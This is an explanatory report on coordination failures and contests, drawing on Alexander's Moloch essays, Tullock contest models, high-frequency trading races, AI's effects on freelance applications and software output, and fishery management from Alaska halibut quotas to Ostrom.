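# Coordination failures in competitive systems and how technological change alters them

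## What a coordination failure is and what has kept such failures in check

A coordination failure is an outcome that every participant likes less than another outcome they could reach by acting together. Examples include arms races, overfishing, and firms cutting safety spending to keep up with each other. Such failures can happen even when nobody is stupid or malicious, because each participant makes a sensible choice given what the others are doing.

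The essayist Scott Alexander illustrates how this happens with an imaginary lake in *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), which he republished with a note that the text was about five years old and no longer completely reflected his views. A thousand identical fish farms share the lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. If all thousand pollute, none earns anything. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

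Then a farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste and earns $999, while everyone else drops to $699. In general, when *k* farms run no filter, a farm without one earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*. A farm therefore gains $299 by switching its filter off, however many others have already done so. This makes going without a filter a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. Steve's neighbours have the same incentive to switch off. By the time 400 filters are off, the polluters earn $600, less than they all earned at the start, and the remaining filter users earn $300. When all 1,000 are off, everyone earns zero, but a farm that switched its filter back on alone would lose $299 a month. This situation is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own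 choice.

In Alexander's story the farmers sign a Filter Pact, one man holds out and earns $999, and the pact unravels as others envy him. By the story's own numbers, though, a pact can benefit its members even with some free riders. If *m* farms filter and the rest pollute, each member earns *m* − 300 dollars, so members of any pact larger than 300 earn more than the zero they would get if nobody filtered. But each member would still earn $299 more by leaving, as long as the others carried on. Splitting the lake into private parcels does not help, since waste drifts across the boundaries. Alexander's solution is that Steve declares himself King of the Lake and threatens anyone who runs no filter. Alexander cites the collapse of Canada's Northern cod fishery as evidence that real competitors do not settle such problems voluntarily, though it is good evidence only that they sometimes do not.

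### Three structures

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) discusses the lake alongside thirteen other cases, including arms races, cancer and the US Congress. Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, is Alexander's name for whatever makes people give up things they value for a competitive edge. The cases share an outcome, but their incentives differ, so it helps to distinguish three structures. A smaller lake with two farms, A and B, makes them easy to compare. Each farm earns $1,000 in clean water, and a filter still costs $300. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

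In the **prisoner's dilemma**, defecting is each player's dominant strategy, though both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each unfiltered farm costs both farms $200:

| | B filters | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A filters** | 700, 700 | 500, 800 |
| **A does not** | 800, 500 | 600, 600 |

A does better without the filter in either column, and so, by symmetry, does B. They end at 600 each.

Now change one physical fact. Suppose a single dirty farm ruins the water as thoroughly as two, so that both farms lose $400 if either goes without a filter. This is a **coordination game**, which has several equilibria and in which each player wants to cooperate if enough others will:

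| | B filters | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A filters** | 700, 700 | 300, 600 |
| **A does not** | 600, 300 | 600, 600 |

Farm A wants to filter if it expects farm B to do the same, but not filtering is safer if it doubts that B will. Both filtering and both polluting are therefore equilibria, and the farms can remain in the worse one, where both pollute, just because each expects the other to pollute. The standard version of this problem is the stag hunt, in which hunters can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

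The last structure is the **contest**, in which participants spend resources they will not get back to raise their chance of a prize. Let the water be clean and let a buyer offer one contract worth $600. Each farm can spend $200 on winning it. A farm that outspends its rival wins, and equal spending gives even odds. The table gives the average gain from competing:

| | B spends | B does not |
|---|---|---|
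| **A spends** | 100, 100 | 400, 0 |
| **A does not** | 0, 400 | 300, 300 |

Both spend, so the odds stay even and they use up $400 of the $600. This share, two-thirds here, is called the rent dissipation. With only two levels of spending, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. In real contests, by contrast, the amount is open-ended and the spending buys only position relative to a rival. The economist Robert Frank calls this a positional arms race. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Moloch* (2014), an early reply to Alexander, a reader quoted Frank's account of universities bidding for rank.

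Economists often reserve the term "coordination failure" for the second structure, the coordination game. This report uses the broader sense for convenience, but the two structures differ in how much communication can help. In the coordination game, A has every reason to keep a promise to filter once A believes B will filter too, so exchanging assurances may be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the incentive to break the promise remains. The LessWrong post *Soooo.... why doesn't someone build an app for this??* tries to identify the problems that a sign-up tool could solve. In these problems, people are happy to be seen taking part, cannot sensibly act without expecting others to, and would act if enough others agreed. The post concedes that these conditions exclude many problems.

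Some coordination failures seem to be only a lack of assurance that enough others will join, but people would still have a reason to free-ride if they had that assurance. *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* describes a firm with a million customers who each pay $100 a year, and a rival that charges $150 for the same goods. The firm does something that brings in $10 million a year and appals every customer. A lone boycotter pays $50 extra and costs the firm $100, so it would take 100,000 boycotters to cancel the firm's gain. A customer who is confident that 100,000 others are boycotting can keep her $50 and leave the boycott to them. Her own decision matters only if it brings the total up to the number needed.

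### Selection by competition

The farmers choose what they do, but competition can bring about the same result without anyone choosing it, by replacing those who decline. Alexander imagines the owner of a garment factory in a cutthroat trade who would like to pay his workers more. If he does, he has to raise his prices, and he loses customers and goes bankrupt. The owners who paid less stay in business. Once all of them pay less, none has a price advantage, and the higher wages are gone. Everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but everyone's absolute position is worse. The process starts again with the next opportunity to trade away something of value.

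The speed of selection depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose firms that make some sacrifice grow 10 per cent faster each year than firms that do not. The ratio of the first kind to the second rises by a factor of 1.1 a year, so the first kind takes about 96 years to go from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100. With a 50 per cent advantage it takes about 23. Weak selection is slow enough for laws, tastes and products to change first. Selection occurs only if the sacrifice confers an advantage and that advantage decides which firms survive.

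Alexander partly allows for this. He expects competition to reduce participants to subsistence only where it is intense. Where it is milder, he describes a lasting failure to improve. For example, scientists may all know of a better statistical method but keep using the old one, because any scientist who switched alone would publish less striking results.

### Alexander's four restraints

If selection works this way, why is anything left to sacrifice? Alexander gives four reasons, and argues that technology threatens each of them.

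Alexander begins with surplus resources. When a whale carcass sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it eat far more than they need, until others arrive and breed. He thinks humanity is in a similar period, with more resources than its population needs. Malthus described the opposite condition, in which population grows until it uses up any gain. A surplus leaves room for art, leisure and scruples. Alexander accepts that technology has so far created surplus, but he argues that much more advanced technology will reverse this, when someone can copy workers or minds as easily as software and the copies multiply until they use up the surplus.

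Physical limits are the second restraint. A slaveholder who denies his slaves food and sleep gets less work out of them, so even one with no conscience stops at some point. Stimulants and tracking devices move that point, and machines that never sleep remove it. In a comment under Armstrong's post, Kaj Sotala argued more generally that organisms lose costly adaptations when the constraint behind them disappears, as polar bears would lose their fur in a warm Arctic. He suggested that much of what people value in themselves may be an adaptation to constraints that technology will lift. The analogy was tentative, and Sotala was looking for a biologist to check it.

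Markets and elections also limit coordination failures because they depend on satisfying people. An Ethiopian coffee plantation may be run only for profit, but it still has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. This restraint weakens if customers keep buying coffee grown with a pesticide that nobody has noticed is harmful, or if robots replace the coffee pickers. Politicians similarly have to satisfy voters to win elections, though Alexander expects better techniques of persuasion to make this less necessary.

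The fourth restraint is deliberate coordination through rules backed by penalties. Governments are the main source of it, but guilds, professional codes, religions and groups of friends also provide it. Alexander grants that technology helps, since the internet lets people find each other and organise. But coordination needs most of the available force on its side, and a machine far more intelligent than people would outmatch all of them combined. He also worries about inventions, such as untraceable markets, that put some conduct beyond the reach of any rule. He concludes that "our coordination power will not be nearly up to the task". His proposed solution is a superintelligence that shares human values and can suppress every competitor.

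This argument rests on illustrations, which support its claim about direction better than any claim about timing. Alexander describes the limit "as technology approaches infinity", which leaves open what happens in the decades before. He also treats "technology" as a single force, though his own lake example suggests that its effects vary. Before someone invented the filter, a thousand farms on the lake had no way to make money; the $700 each could earn if all of them filtered exists only because of the invention. Suppose a better design then cuts the filter's price from $300 to $30. Universal filtering would now be worth $970 a farm, but still no farm would filter, because a filter returns its owner only $1. Once the price drops below $1, farms filter without any pact or king. So improvements in the same technology first create the failure, then increase the loss from it, and may finally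 end it.

### Two early replies

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post on the blog Nintil, responds to the essay almost line by line. One of its main objections is that true one-shot dilemmas are rare. People mostly deal with each other repeatedly, which lets them reward good conduct and punish bad, and experiments find cooperation even where textbook theory predicts none. The other is that people are not wholly selfish. The post argues that Alexander's pessimistic conclusion depends on people being 100 per cent selfish and no longer follows if they are 95 per cent selfish.

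The lake example can be used to check that second claim. Running a filter costs a farmer $299 net and brings the other 999 farms a total of $999. A farmer who values a dollar to a neighbour at 5 cents counts that benefit as about $50 and leaves the filter off. He would have to value that dollar at about 30 cents to run the filter. That takes much more goodwill than the small amount Nintil has in mind, though not extraordinary altruism. If profits decide which farms survive, generous farmers are also at a constant disadvantage.

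Nintil is more convincing on another of Alexander's hypotheticals, a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must kill anyone who refuses or objects. Nintil imagines someone saying at a family dinner that the system is absurd. The family agrees and does not kill him, and the agreement spreads from household to household. This is persuasive because the country is stuck in a coordination game. Everybody would happily stop if the others stopped, so finding out what the others think would solve most of the problem. It would not help the polluters on the lake, who already know what their neighbours think.

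*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* also disputes some of Alexander's facts. He lists governments undercutting each other on taxes and regulation among his traps, but the blog cites research that found no such undercutting in pollution control. It concedes almost all of his point about education, where students compete for credentials that mostly signal ability.

Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, objected more narrowly that technology also spreads information, which repairs some of the links that Alexander expects to break. If the coffee is making people ill, journalists and bloggers can find out, and the story is easy to publicise. A commenter replied that the US food industry had lobbied successfully for laws against filming on farms, and that companies can afford longer legal fights than bloggers can. Armstrong had already said the remedy would not work in every case.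 It works best for harms that a customer can feel or a laboratory can measure.

*Moloch* also argues that competition for votes rewards some substance as well as appearance. Substance will disappear if a party can win on appearance alone. But if different voters insist on different things, so that a party needs a minimum of both, even ruthless optimisation preserves some of each. Whether a given market or election requires both is a factual question, and the answer can change.

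It is reasonable to treat Alexander's whole argument as a hypothesis with parts that can fail separately. Surplus might keep growing faster than competitors can use it up. Cheaper tools might reduce or increase what rivals spend against each other. Firms and governments might still need the people they serve, even with machines to do the work. Cheaper communication and monitoring might make agreements hold where the Filter Pact did not.

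## Contests: why cheaper effort need not reduce waste

New tools often let the rivals in a contest, such as the two farms competing for a contract, buy the same effort for less money. In the standard model of a contest, cheaper effort leaves the rivalry just as wasteful.

*Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) traces the model to the economist Gordon Tullock's work of 1967 and 1974 and to the study of rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture a privilege, such as an import licence, instead of producing something. Suppose *n* players compete for a prize worth *V*. Each chooses an amount of effort *x*, which costs *c* per unit whether or not the player wins. A player's chance of winning is her *x*ʳ divided by the sum of all the players' *x*ʳ. The exponent *r* measures how strongly differences in effort affect the odds. If one of two players makes twice the effort of the other, her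 odds of winning are 2 to 1 when *r* is 1 and 4 to 1 when *r* is 2.

Each player adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to her expected winnings. When all the players are alike, each of them reaches that point at a spending of

*cx* = *rV*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

so together they spend *rV*(*n* − 1)/*n*. The unit cost *c* does not appear in the total.

For example, suppose two players compete for a $100 prize and *r* = 1. Each spends $25. If a unit of effort costs $1, each makes 25 units of effort, wins half the time and gains $25 on average. Now a tool cuts the cost to 50 cents per unit. If both players stayed at 25 units, each would spend only $12.50 and gain $37.50. But a player who went up to 50 units would win two times in three and gain about $41.70. Her rival has the same incentive, so both end up making 50 units, twice as many as before, and each still spends $25 and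 gains $25.

The number of players and the value of *r* do change the total. For a prize of 100, the players together spend:

| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 players** | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| **10 players** | 45 | 90 | 100 |

The formula holds only when *r* is at most *n*/(*n* − 1). Above that level, players who followed it would lose money on average, so they vary their spending unpredictably instead. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) puts their expected gain at zero in that range, so their total spending equals the prize on average. Ten players with *r* = 2 therefore spend an average of 100 in total, not the 180 given by the formula.

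Cheaper tools can also bring in more players. With *r* = 1, each of *n* players gains *V*/*n*² before entry costs. If it costs 12 to enter a contest for a prize of 100, two players enter and a third would lose money. Their effort and entry costs total 74. If a tool cuts the entry cost to 2, seven players enter and the total rises to almost 100. Open fisheries attract extra boats for a similar reason. *Optimal Sequential Contests* shows that even a few players are enough to use up nearly the whole prize if they move in turn and see what earlier players did.

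### Unequal access to the tool

In these examples, all players get the tool at once. If only one player has it, waste falls. Let *r* be 1 again, and let a unit of effort cost one player 1 and the other 3. The first exerts 18.75 units of effort and the second 6.25, so each spends 18.75 and the total is 37.5 instead of 50. The player with the tool wins three times in four. Her rival would gain too little from spending more, and she can stay ahead without spending much.

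This lower level of waste may not last, because the weaker player has a good reason to buy the tool too. Suppose both players start with a unit cost of 3, and a tool that reduces it to 1 is on sale for 10. The table gives each player's average gain after paying for the tool:

| | B buys | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys** | 15, 15 | 46.25, 6.25 |
| **A does not** | 6.25, 46.25 | 25, 25 |

Buying the tool is a dominant strategy, so both players buy it and each ends with 15 instead of 25. The contest over effort thus creates a prisoner's dilemma over equipment. Effort is two-thirds cheaper for each player, but the only lasting change in their finances is the 10 each paid for the tool.

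According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), Tullock's 1980 work considered deliberately making contests unequal by biasing them or restricting entry. Both remedies favour some competitors over others who may be better.

The result that the cost of effort doesn't affect waste depends on Tullock's formula, in which only the ratio between efforts matters. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) studies contests in which many people compete for a fixed number of awards and luck adds a random amount to each person's score. If the cost of effort rises with its square, halving the cost parameter doubles the share of the awards' value that competitors use up, because an extra point of effort is worth just as much when everyone is already working hard. Other contests are less wasteful than the simple model suggests. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026)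 proves that rivals who fight a finite series of battles never use up the whole prize, since a player who falls behind has less reason to keep spending.

How a new technology changes a contest therefore depends less on how much easier it makes each unit of effort than on whether it makes small differences in effort decisive, how many new competitors it lets in, and whether one rival can keep it from the others.

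### The race for speed in financial trading

Stock trading provides an unusually clear example of this kind of contest. Trading firms post prices at which they will buy or sell a share. When news makes those prices briefly out of date, the firm that posted them rushes to cancel, while other firms rush to trade at the old prices. An exchange that handles messages one at a time gives the whole gain to the firm whose message arrives first, even by a millionth of a second, so *r* in Tullock's model is very large. Faster equipment does not remove the prize, because one firm's message still arrives before the others.

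Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blamed this race on the design of the exchanges and proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders over a fraction of a second and then execute them together at a single price. Being slightly faster would then rarely help. Several firms that spotted the same out-of-date price would have to outbid each other, which would pass the gain to the firm on the other side of the trade. But an exchange that sells fast connections has a financial reason to keep the race going.

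Ordinary trading records show only the winner of a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used firms' messages to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they could see the losers too. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages about FTSE 350 shares over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's summary, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

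For the shares of the hundred largest companies, Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute per share. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20 per cent of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price change, but the researchers estimate that races are worth around $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. They estimate the cost at roughly 0.5 basis points of trading value, or $5 on a trade of $100,000, and calculate that a market design without these races would reduce the cost of liquidity (the ability to trade readily) by 17 per cent.

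The $5 billion is an extrapolation from London in 2015. It measures the size of the prize, and firms could spend much less than that on speed if a few of them have a lasting lead. Investors bear the cost either way, but only the part that goes into equipment is waste, since the rest becomes the winners' profits.

### Job applications that take no effort to write

Speed matters little to anyone outside the race, but employers can learn something about applicants from written job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened on Freelancer.com when chatbots made applications easier to write. Employers there post short jobs, and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024.

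Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it addressed the particular job. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on a job and her application. The average job drew 28.9 applications before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 62.7 afterwards, while the average time per application fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 43 minutes of applicants' time per job before and 68 minutes after. The comparison is rough because many applications have no usable time record, the later time figure covers only the last few months, and more people may have joined the site for other reasons. Still, the total time workers spent competing for a job seems to have risen, even though each application took less time. Judging by their clicks, employers considered only about five more applications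 per job, 17 compared with 12 before.

The proposals also lost much of their value as evidence. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting her price by $26. By 2024, the same difference in score was equivalent to a $15 cut. Earlier, workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote better-tailored ones and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Among proposals that workers wrote with the site's own AI tool, the ones that took longer scored lower.

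Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by simulating a model of the earlier market without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fell by 5 per cent. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by 1 per cent, even though nobody spent any time writing proposals. The benefit of helping employers choose had therefore slightly outweighed the effort of writing them. The simulation leaves out the large increase in applications, so it estimates only the effect of losing information, not the whole effect of AI.

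Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied actual outcomes on the same site, using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. The site introduced its AI tool that April, but only for workers on certain paid plans, which allowed a comparison with workers who lacked access. Access made letters better tailored and raised a worker's chance of a reply from the employer by about 5 per cent, though the estimate for replies was not robust. Across the market, the link between a tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52 per cent. Employers gave more weight to reputation on the site, whose link with replies strengthened by 22 per cent. Total hiring, wages and completed jobs showed no detectable change.

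This is what one would expect of a contest, where a tool may help the worker who has it without adding to the number of jobs. It also casts some doubt on the simulated losses, at least in the short run. But the data end five months after the tool appeared, when it had written only 17 per cent of letters, and a shift towards reputation could hurt newcomers in ways that would not show in the totals. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) use a model to show that applicants' access to AI can reduce or increase an evaluator's mistakes, so which of the two happens is an empirical question.

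Competition can also shift from written applications to price. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) studied the freelancing site Upwork and found that after ChatGPT's release, in the job categories most exposed to AI, price mattered more for predicting whom clients wanted, and information about workers' skills and experience mattered less. When a worker wins by charging $10 less, the employer gains that $10, whereas nobody gains from an hour spent on an application that goes unread.

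### More code, about as many users

In software, a large increase in effort has also produced a much smaller increase in results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, recorded 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more software releases.

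Apple's store also received more new apps, with between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Downloads of new apps did not rise in Google's store, nor did downloads of new extensions in the Chrome store.

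Competition for a fixed amount of attention cannot explain the gap between commits and releases, because the gap opens before any user has seen the product. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to bottlenecks, because people still have to review, test and combine the code. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports the same explanation, and Demirer adds there that better AI could remove some of the bottlenecks. The estimates in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* imply that even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage of production by only about 59 per cent if human work there stayed the same.

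A contest more plausibly explains the flat use of new apps, because users have limited time and search rankings can show only so many products. But the extra apps may simply be worse, since AI makes it worthwhile to publish ideas that nobody would have pursued before. Users may also need more than three months to find good new apps. Demirer and colleagues cannot separate poor quality from scarce attention with their data. Comparing apps of similar quality from before and after the surge would help, because if the later ones have fewer users, crowding is part of the cause. The data also omit software that companies write for their own use, which may not have to compete for users.

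### When effort is not wasted

In Tullock's model, effort is useful only for winning. The main objection to calling this effort waste is that rivals often produce something valuable in the process. Two laboratories competing for a patent may discover things that help other researchers, and competing job applicants give employers information.

One way to judge how much of the effort in a contest is useful is to imagine every rival cutting its effort by half. In Tullock's model, everyone's chance of winning stays the same, so the useful part is whatever other people would miss. If all trading firms were ten microseconds slower, prices would reflect news that much later, and hardly anyone would notice. If all laboratories did half as much research, some discoveries would come later or not at all, but the loss would be smaller than the cut in research because rivals often duplicate each other's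 work.

Cheaper tools can reduce this waste when effort also benefits outsiders. In the earlier example, two players spend $50 between them to compete for $100. If each unit of their effort also produces 40 cents' worth of useful knowledge for others, then at $1 a unit they buy 50 units and produce $20 of knowledge, so the net waste is $30. When the unit cost falls to 50 cents, they still spend $50, but they buy 100 units and produce $40 of knowledge, so the net waste falls to $10. If the unit cost fell below 40 cents, the contest would benefit society overall, even though the competitors would gain nothing from the cheaper effort. If effort instead harms outsiders, as when rivals give up safety for speed, the same tools increase the harm.

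## Shared resources: how better tools speed depletion

When competitors share a natural resource, such as a fish stock or a pasture, their effort uses up what they are competing for, whereas in Tullock's model it does not change the size of the prize. Better tools can then leave everyone with less, because the difficulty of reaching the resource had protected it. That protection is the clearest case of Alexander's second restraint, the physical limit.

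### A fishery that anyone can enter

In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced overfishing to the sea's lack of economic rent, meaning profit beyond the cost of fishing. His argument became half of the Gordon-Schaefer model, the standard model of an open fishery. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) sets out the model in full.

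Let *X* be the stock of fish, *K* the stock that an unfished sea would hold and *g* the growth rate. The stock grows by *gX*(1 − *X*/*K*) a year. Growth is slow when few fish remain to breed and when the sea is nearly full, and it is fastest when the stock is half of *K*. Each boat catches *qX* a year, where *q* is the catching power of its gear. If fish sell at a price *p* and a boat costs *c* a year to run, the boat's profit is *pqX* − *c*. New boats enter while this is positive and leave when it is negative, so the stock settles at

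*X* = *c*/(*pq*)

and the fleet's catch then equals the stock's yearly growth.

Suppose *g* = 0.4, *K* = 1,000, *p* = 1 and *c* = 6. The last column of the table gives the most a single owner of the whole fishery could earn each year by choosing the number of boats. A boat that fishes for half the year counts as half a boat.

| Catching power *q* | Boats | Stock | Yearly catch | Fleet's profit | Single owner's profit |
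|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16 | 600 | 96 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 14 | 300 | 84 | 0 | 49 |
| 0.04 | 8.5 | 150 | 51 | 0 | 72 |

Each time catching power doubles, the stock halves. The boats make no profit in any row, but the profit they miss out on grows from 16 to 72. A single owner with the best gear would run about four boats and keep the stock at 575.

Like the filters on Alexander's lake, better fishing gear has different effects at different stages. When *q* is below 0.006, nobody can fish at a profit and the sea stays full. Between 0.006 and 0.012, better gear raises the yearly catch, up to a maximum of 100. Above 0.012, it reduces the catch. Lowering the cost of fishing affects the stock in the same way as improving the gear, because only the ratio *c*/(*pq*) matters. A fuel subsidy that halves the cost of running a boat, for instance, also halves the stock.

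The model also shows why people might not notice the decline. Each boat's catch is *qX*, which always settles at *c*/*p*, or 6 in the example. A regulator who judged the stock by the catch per boat would see no change between the first row and the last, even though three-quarters of the fish were gone.

Better traps seem to have hidden a decline in Norway's lobsters. *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery* combined local knowledge of old fishing gear with experimental fishing to measure how much better newer traps were. Fishermen had adopted a more effective two-chamber trap in the 1980s. Uncorrected catch rates suggested that the lobster population had been stable since then, but correcting for the new trap showed a substantial decline.

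The model assumes that a boat's catch falls in proportion to the stock, which makes the last fish expensive to find. If a species gathers in schools and sonar can locate the schools, boats may keep making good catches until very few fish remain. The stock would then have less protection than the table suggests.

### How fast fishing power grows

In 2019, Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly estimated from more than 50 earlier studies that equipment such as GPS and echo-sounders had raised vessels' ability to catch fish by an average of 2 per cent a year, according to SeafoodSource's *Technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years, pressuring stocks*. In a University of British Columbia release, Palomares explains that ten boats would have the power of twenty a generation later. According to the release, fisheries managers usually ignore this growth. A regulator who limits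 only the number of boats or their days at sea would have to halve that limit every 35 years just to keep the fleet's power constant.

Later estimates vary by type of fleet. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* (Rousseau, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) estimates growth in catching power from increases in catch per unit of effort that changes in fish numbers could not explain. The average was 3.5 per cent a year, with 1.4 per cent for industrial fleets and 5 per cent for small-scale ones. At 5 per cent, catching power doubles in about 14 years.

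Rousseau, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of global marine fishing fleets and the response of fished resources*, estimated that the world's fishing fleet also grew, from 1.7 million vessels in 1950 to 3.7 million in 2015. In most countries, the catch per unit of effort, adjusted for better technology, fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. In the simple model, this would mean stocks had fallen by four-fifths. The actual decline is less certain because fleets have moved to new waters and species, and the adjustment for technology is an estimate.

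Higher demand for fish could also have increased fishing effort. *A coupled human-Earth model perspective on long-term trends* tested this by simulating the world's fisheries under open access. Neither historical fish prices nor historical fishing costs alone could reproduce the rise in catches over the twentieth century. This suggests that demand was not the main cause and that better technology is the more likely one.

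### Alaska's two-day halibut season

A government can protect a stock by limiting the total catch, but the boats then race each other for shares of it, as they did in Alaska's halibut fishery. *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* (Kotlarov, 2018) describes how halibut recovered quickly after the United States closed its waters to foreign fleets in 1976. Many American boats then joined the fishery, and managers kept the catch down by closing the season earlier and earlier. The season lasted about 125 days in 1975, about 25 in 1980 and only two or three by the late 1980s, when thousands of boats took part.

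Because the total catch was limited, this was a contest like the ones in the previous section. A faster boat won its owner a larger share of the halibut, but when everyone had faster boats, the season just got shorter. Fishermen took more risks, and so much fish arrived at once that processors had to freeze it. Crews also left behind gear that went on killing fish. Kotlarov reports that it killed an average of 1.8 million pounds of halibut a year before the rules changed.

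In 1995, the halibut fishery switched to individual quotas. Each holder owns a percentage of the year's total catch and can take it at any time in the season or sell the right to it. NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024) lists a 1995 season of 245 days, from 15 March to 15 November. According to Kotlarov, deaths at sea fell significantly and losses to abandoned gear dropped by about 90 per cent. Before the switch, the fleet had exceeded the catch limit by up to 7.6 per cent in some areas, but under quotas it has caught an average of 6 per cent less than the limit.

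American fishermen also got higher prices, because they could now sell fresh halibut for most of the year. Part of this gain came at the expense of Canadians, who had introduced quotas earlier and earned a premium by selling fresh fish while Alaska's season was closed. Their prices fell when they had to compete with fresh American halibut.

Before quotas took effect, fishermen also competed for them. They expected the government to hand out quotas for free based on past catches, so some kept fishing at a loss to build up a record.

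More than two decades after the race ended, the total weight of the halibut stock was close to its historic low, according to Kotlarov. Halibut were also unusually small for their age, which lowers the stock's weight even if the number of fish holds steady.

### What catch shares have done elsewhere

Catch shares, which include individual tradable quotas, divide a total catch among individuals or groups. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) compared 121 fisheries that had adopted individual tradable quotas by 2003 with the rest of a database of 11,135 fisheries. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its yearly catch was below 10 per cent of its previous maximum. By that definition, about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003. The rate among fisheries with quotas was about half that of the others.

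Governments may have introduced quotas mainly in fisheries that were already in better condition, so Costello and colleagues matched fisheries by ecosystem, genus or species. The collapse rate was still about 7 percentage points lower with quotas, and each additional year of quotas lowered it by roughly another half a point. This yearly reduction was about enough to cancel the upward trend in collapses elsewhere.

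Two features of the study make this result less certain. It uses low catch as the measure of collapse, but a catch can also be low because managers have set a strict limit, so healthy stocks may be counted as collapsed. Individual quotas also come with a scientific limit on the total catch, so the comparison may combine the benefit of having a limit with the benefit of dividing it into shares.

Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, paired each of 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that did not, and compared how the timing of the catch changed in each pair. On average, boats with catch shares took about a month longer to land 80 per cent of the year's catch, according to Birkenbach's *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"*.

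In a few fisheries, the season became shorter, mostly for cheaper species in places where boats hold quotas for several kinds of fish. Birkenbach's dissertation, *More Value From the Same Fish*, gives the example of New England, where the cod season lengthened and the haddock season shrank. Fishermen may hurry to catch one species so they can take their time over a more valuable one. *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?* examined the same 39 fisheries and found mixed evidence of price increases, which tended to occur for species that people buy fresh.

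Secure rights do not guarantee that owners will conserve a fish stock. Li and colleagues explain that if the stock grows more slowly than other investments, even a single owner may earn the most by catching all the fish and investing the money. Costello and colleagues think this is rare in practice and mainly possible for very slow-growing species.

The more common objections concern who benefits. Alaska gave permanent quotas to people who had owned or leased boats that landed halibut between 1988 and 1990. Working as a crew member or hired skipper did not qualify anyone for quota. The first owners got a valuable asset for free, while newcomers have to buy quota. An auction could have given the public some of that value, but federal law at the time prohibited one.

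The rules were supposed to keep quota owners on their boats, but Kotlarov reports that by 2016 hired skippers were landing over 37 per cent of the halibut caught by vessels that deliver their fish to processors. Small remote ports also lost business to larger ones with better transport. In *Slowing the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith acknowledge that some of the savings from catch shares come from consolidation, which may not benefit the whole fishing community. Auctioning quota or capping how much one owner can hold would divide the gains differently without necessarily bringing back the race to fish.

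### Hardin's prediction and Ostrom's communities

Alaska's solution relied on a government. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that without private ownership or outside coercion, people who share a resource inevitably ruin it. His example was a pasture where each herdsman keeps all the profit from an extra cow but bears only part of the cost of overgrazing. Copeland and Taylor point out in *Trade tragedy and the commons* that Gordon had analysed the problem before Hardin made it famous. Karpoff (2021) criticises Hardin for favouring coercive solutions and neglecting the earlier research on property rights.

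The political scientist Elinor Ostrom disputed the claim that depletion is inevitable, citing field evidence of many communities that had managed shared resources successfully by making and enforcing their own rules. Li and colleagues list several of the eight features she identified in lasting arrangements, including clear boundaries, effective monitoring, penalties that start small and increase with repeated offences, and cheap ways to settle disputes.

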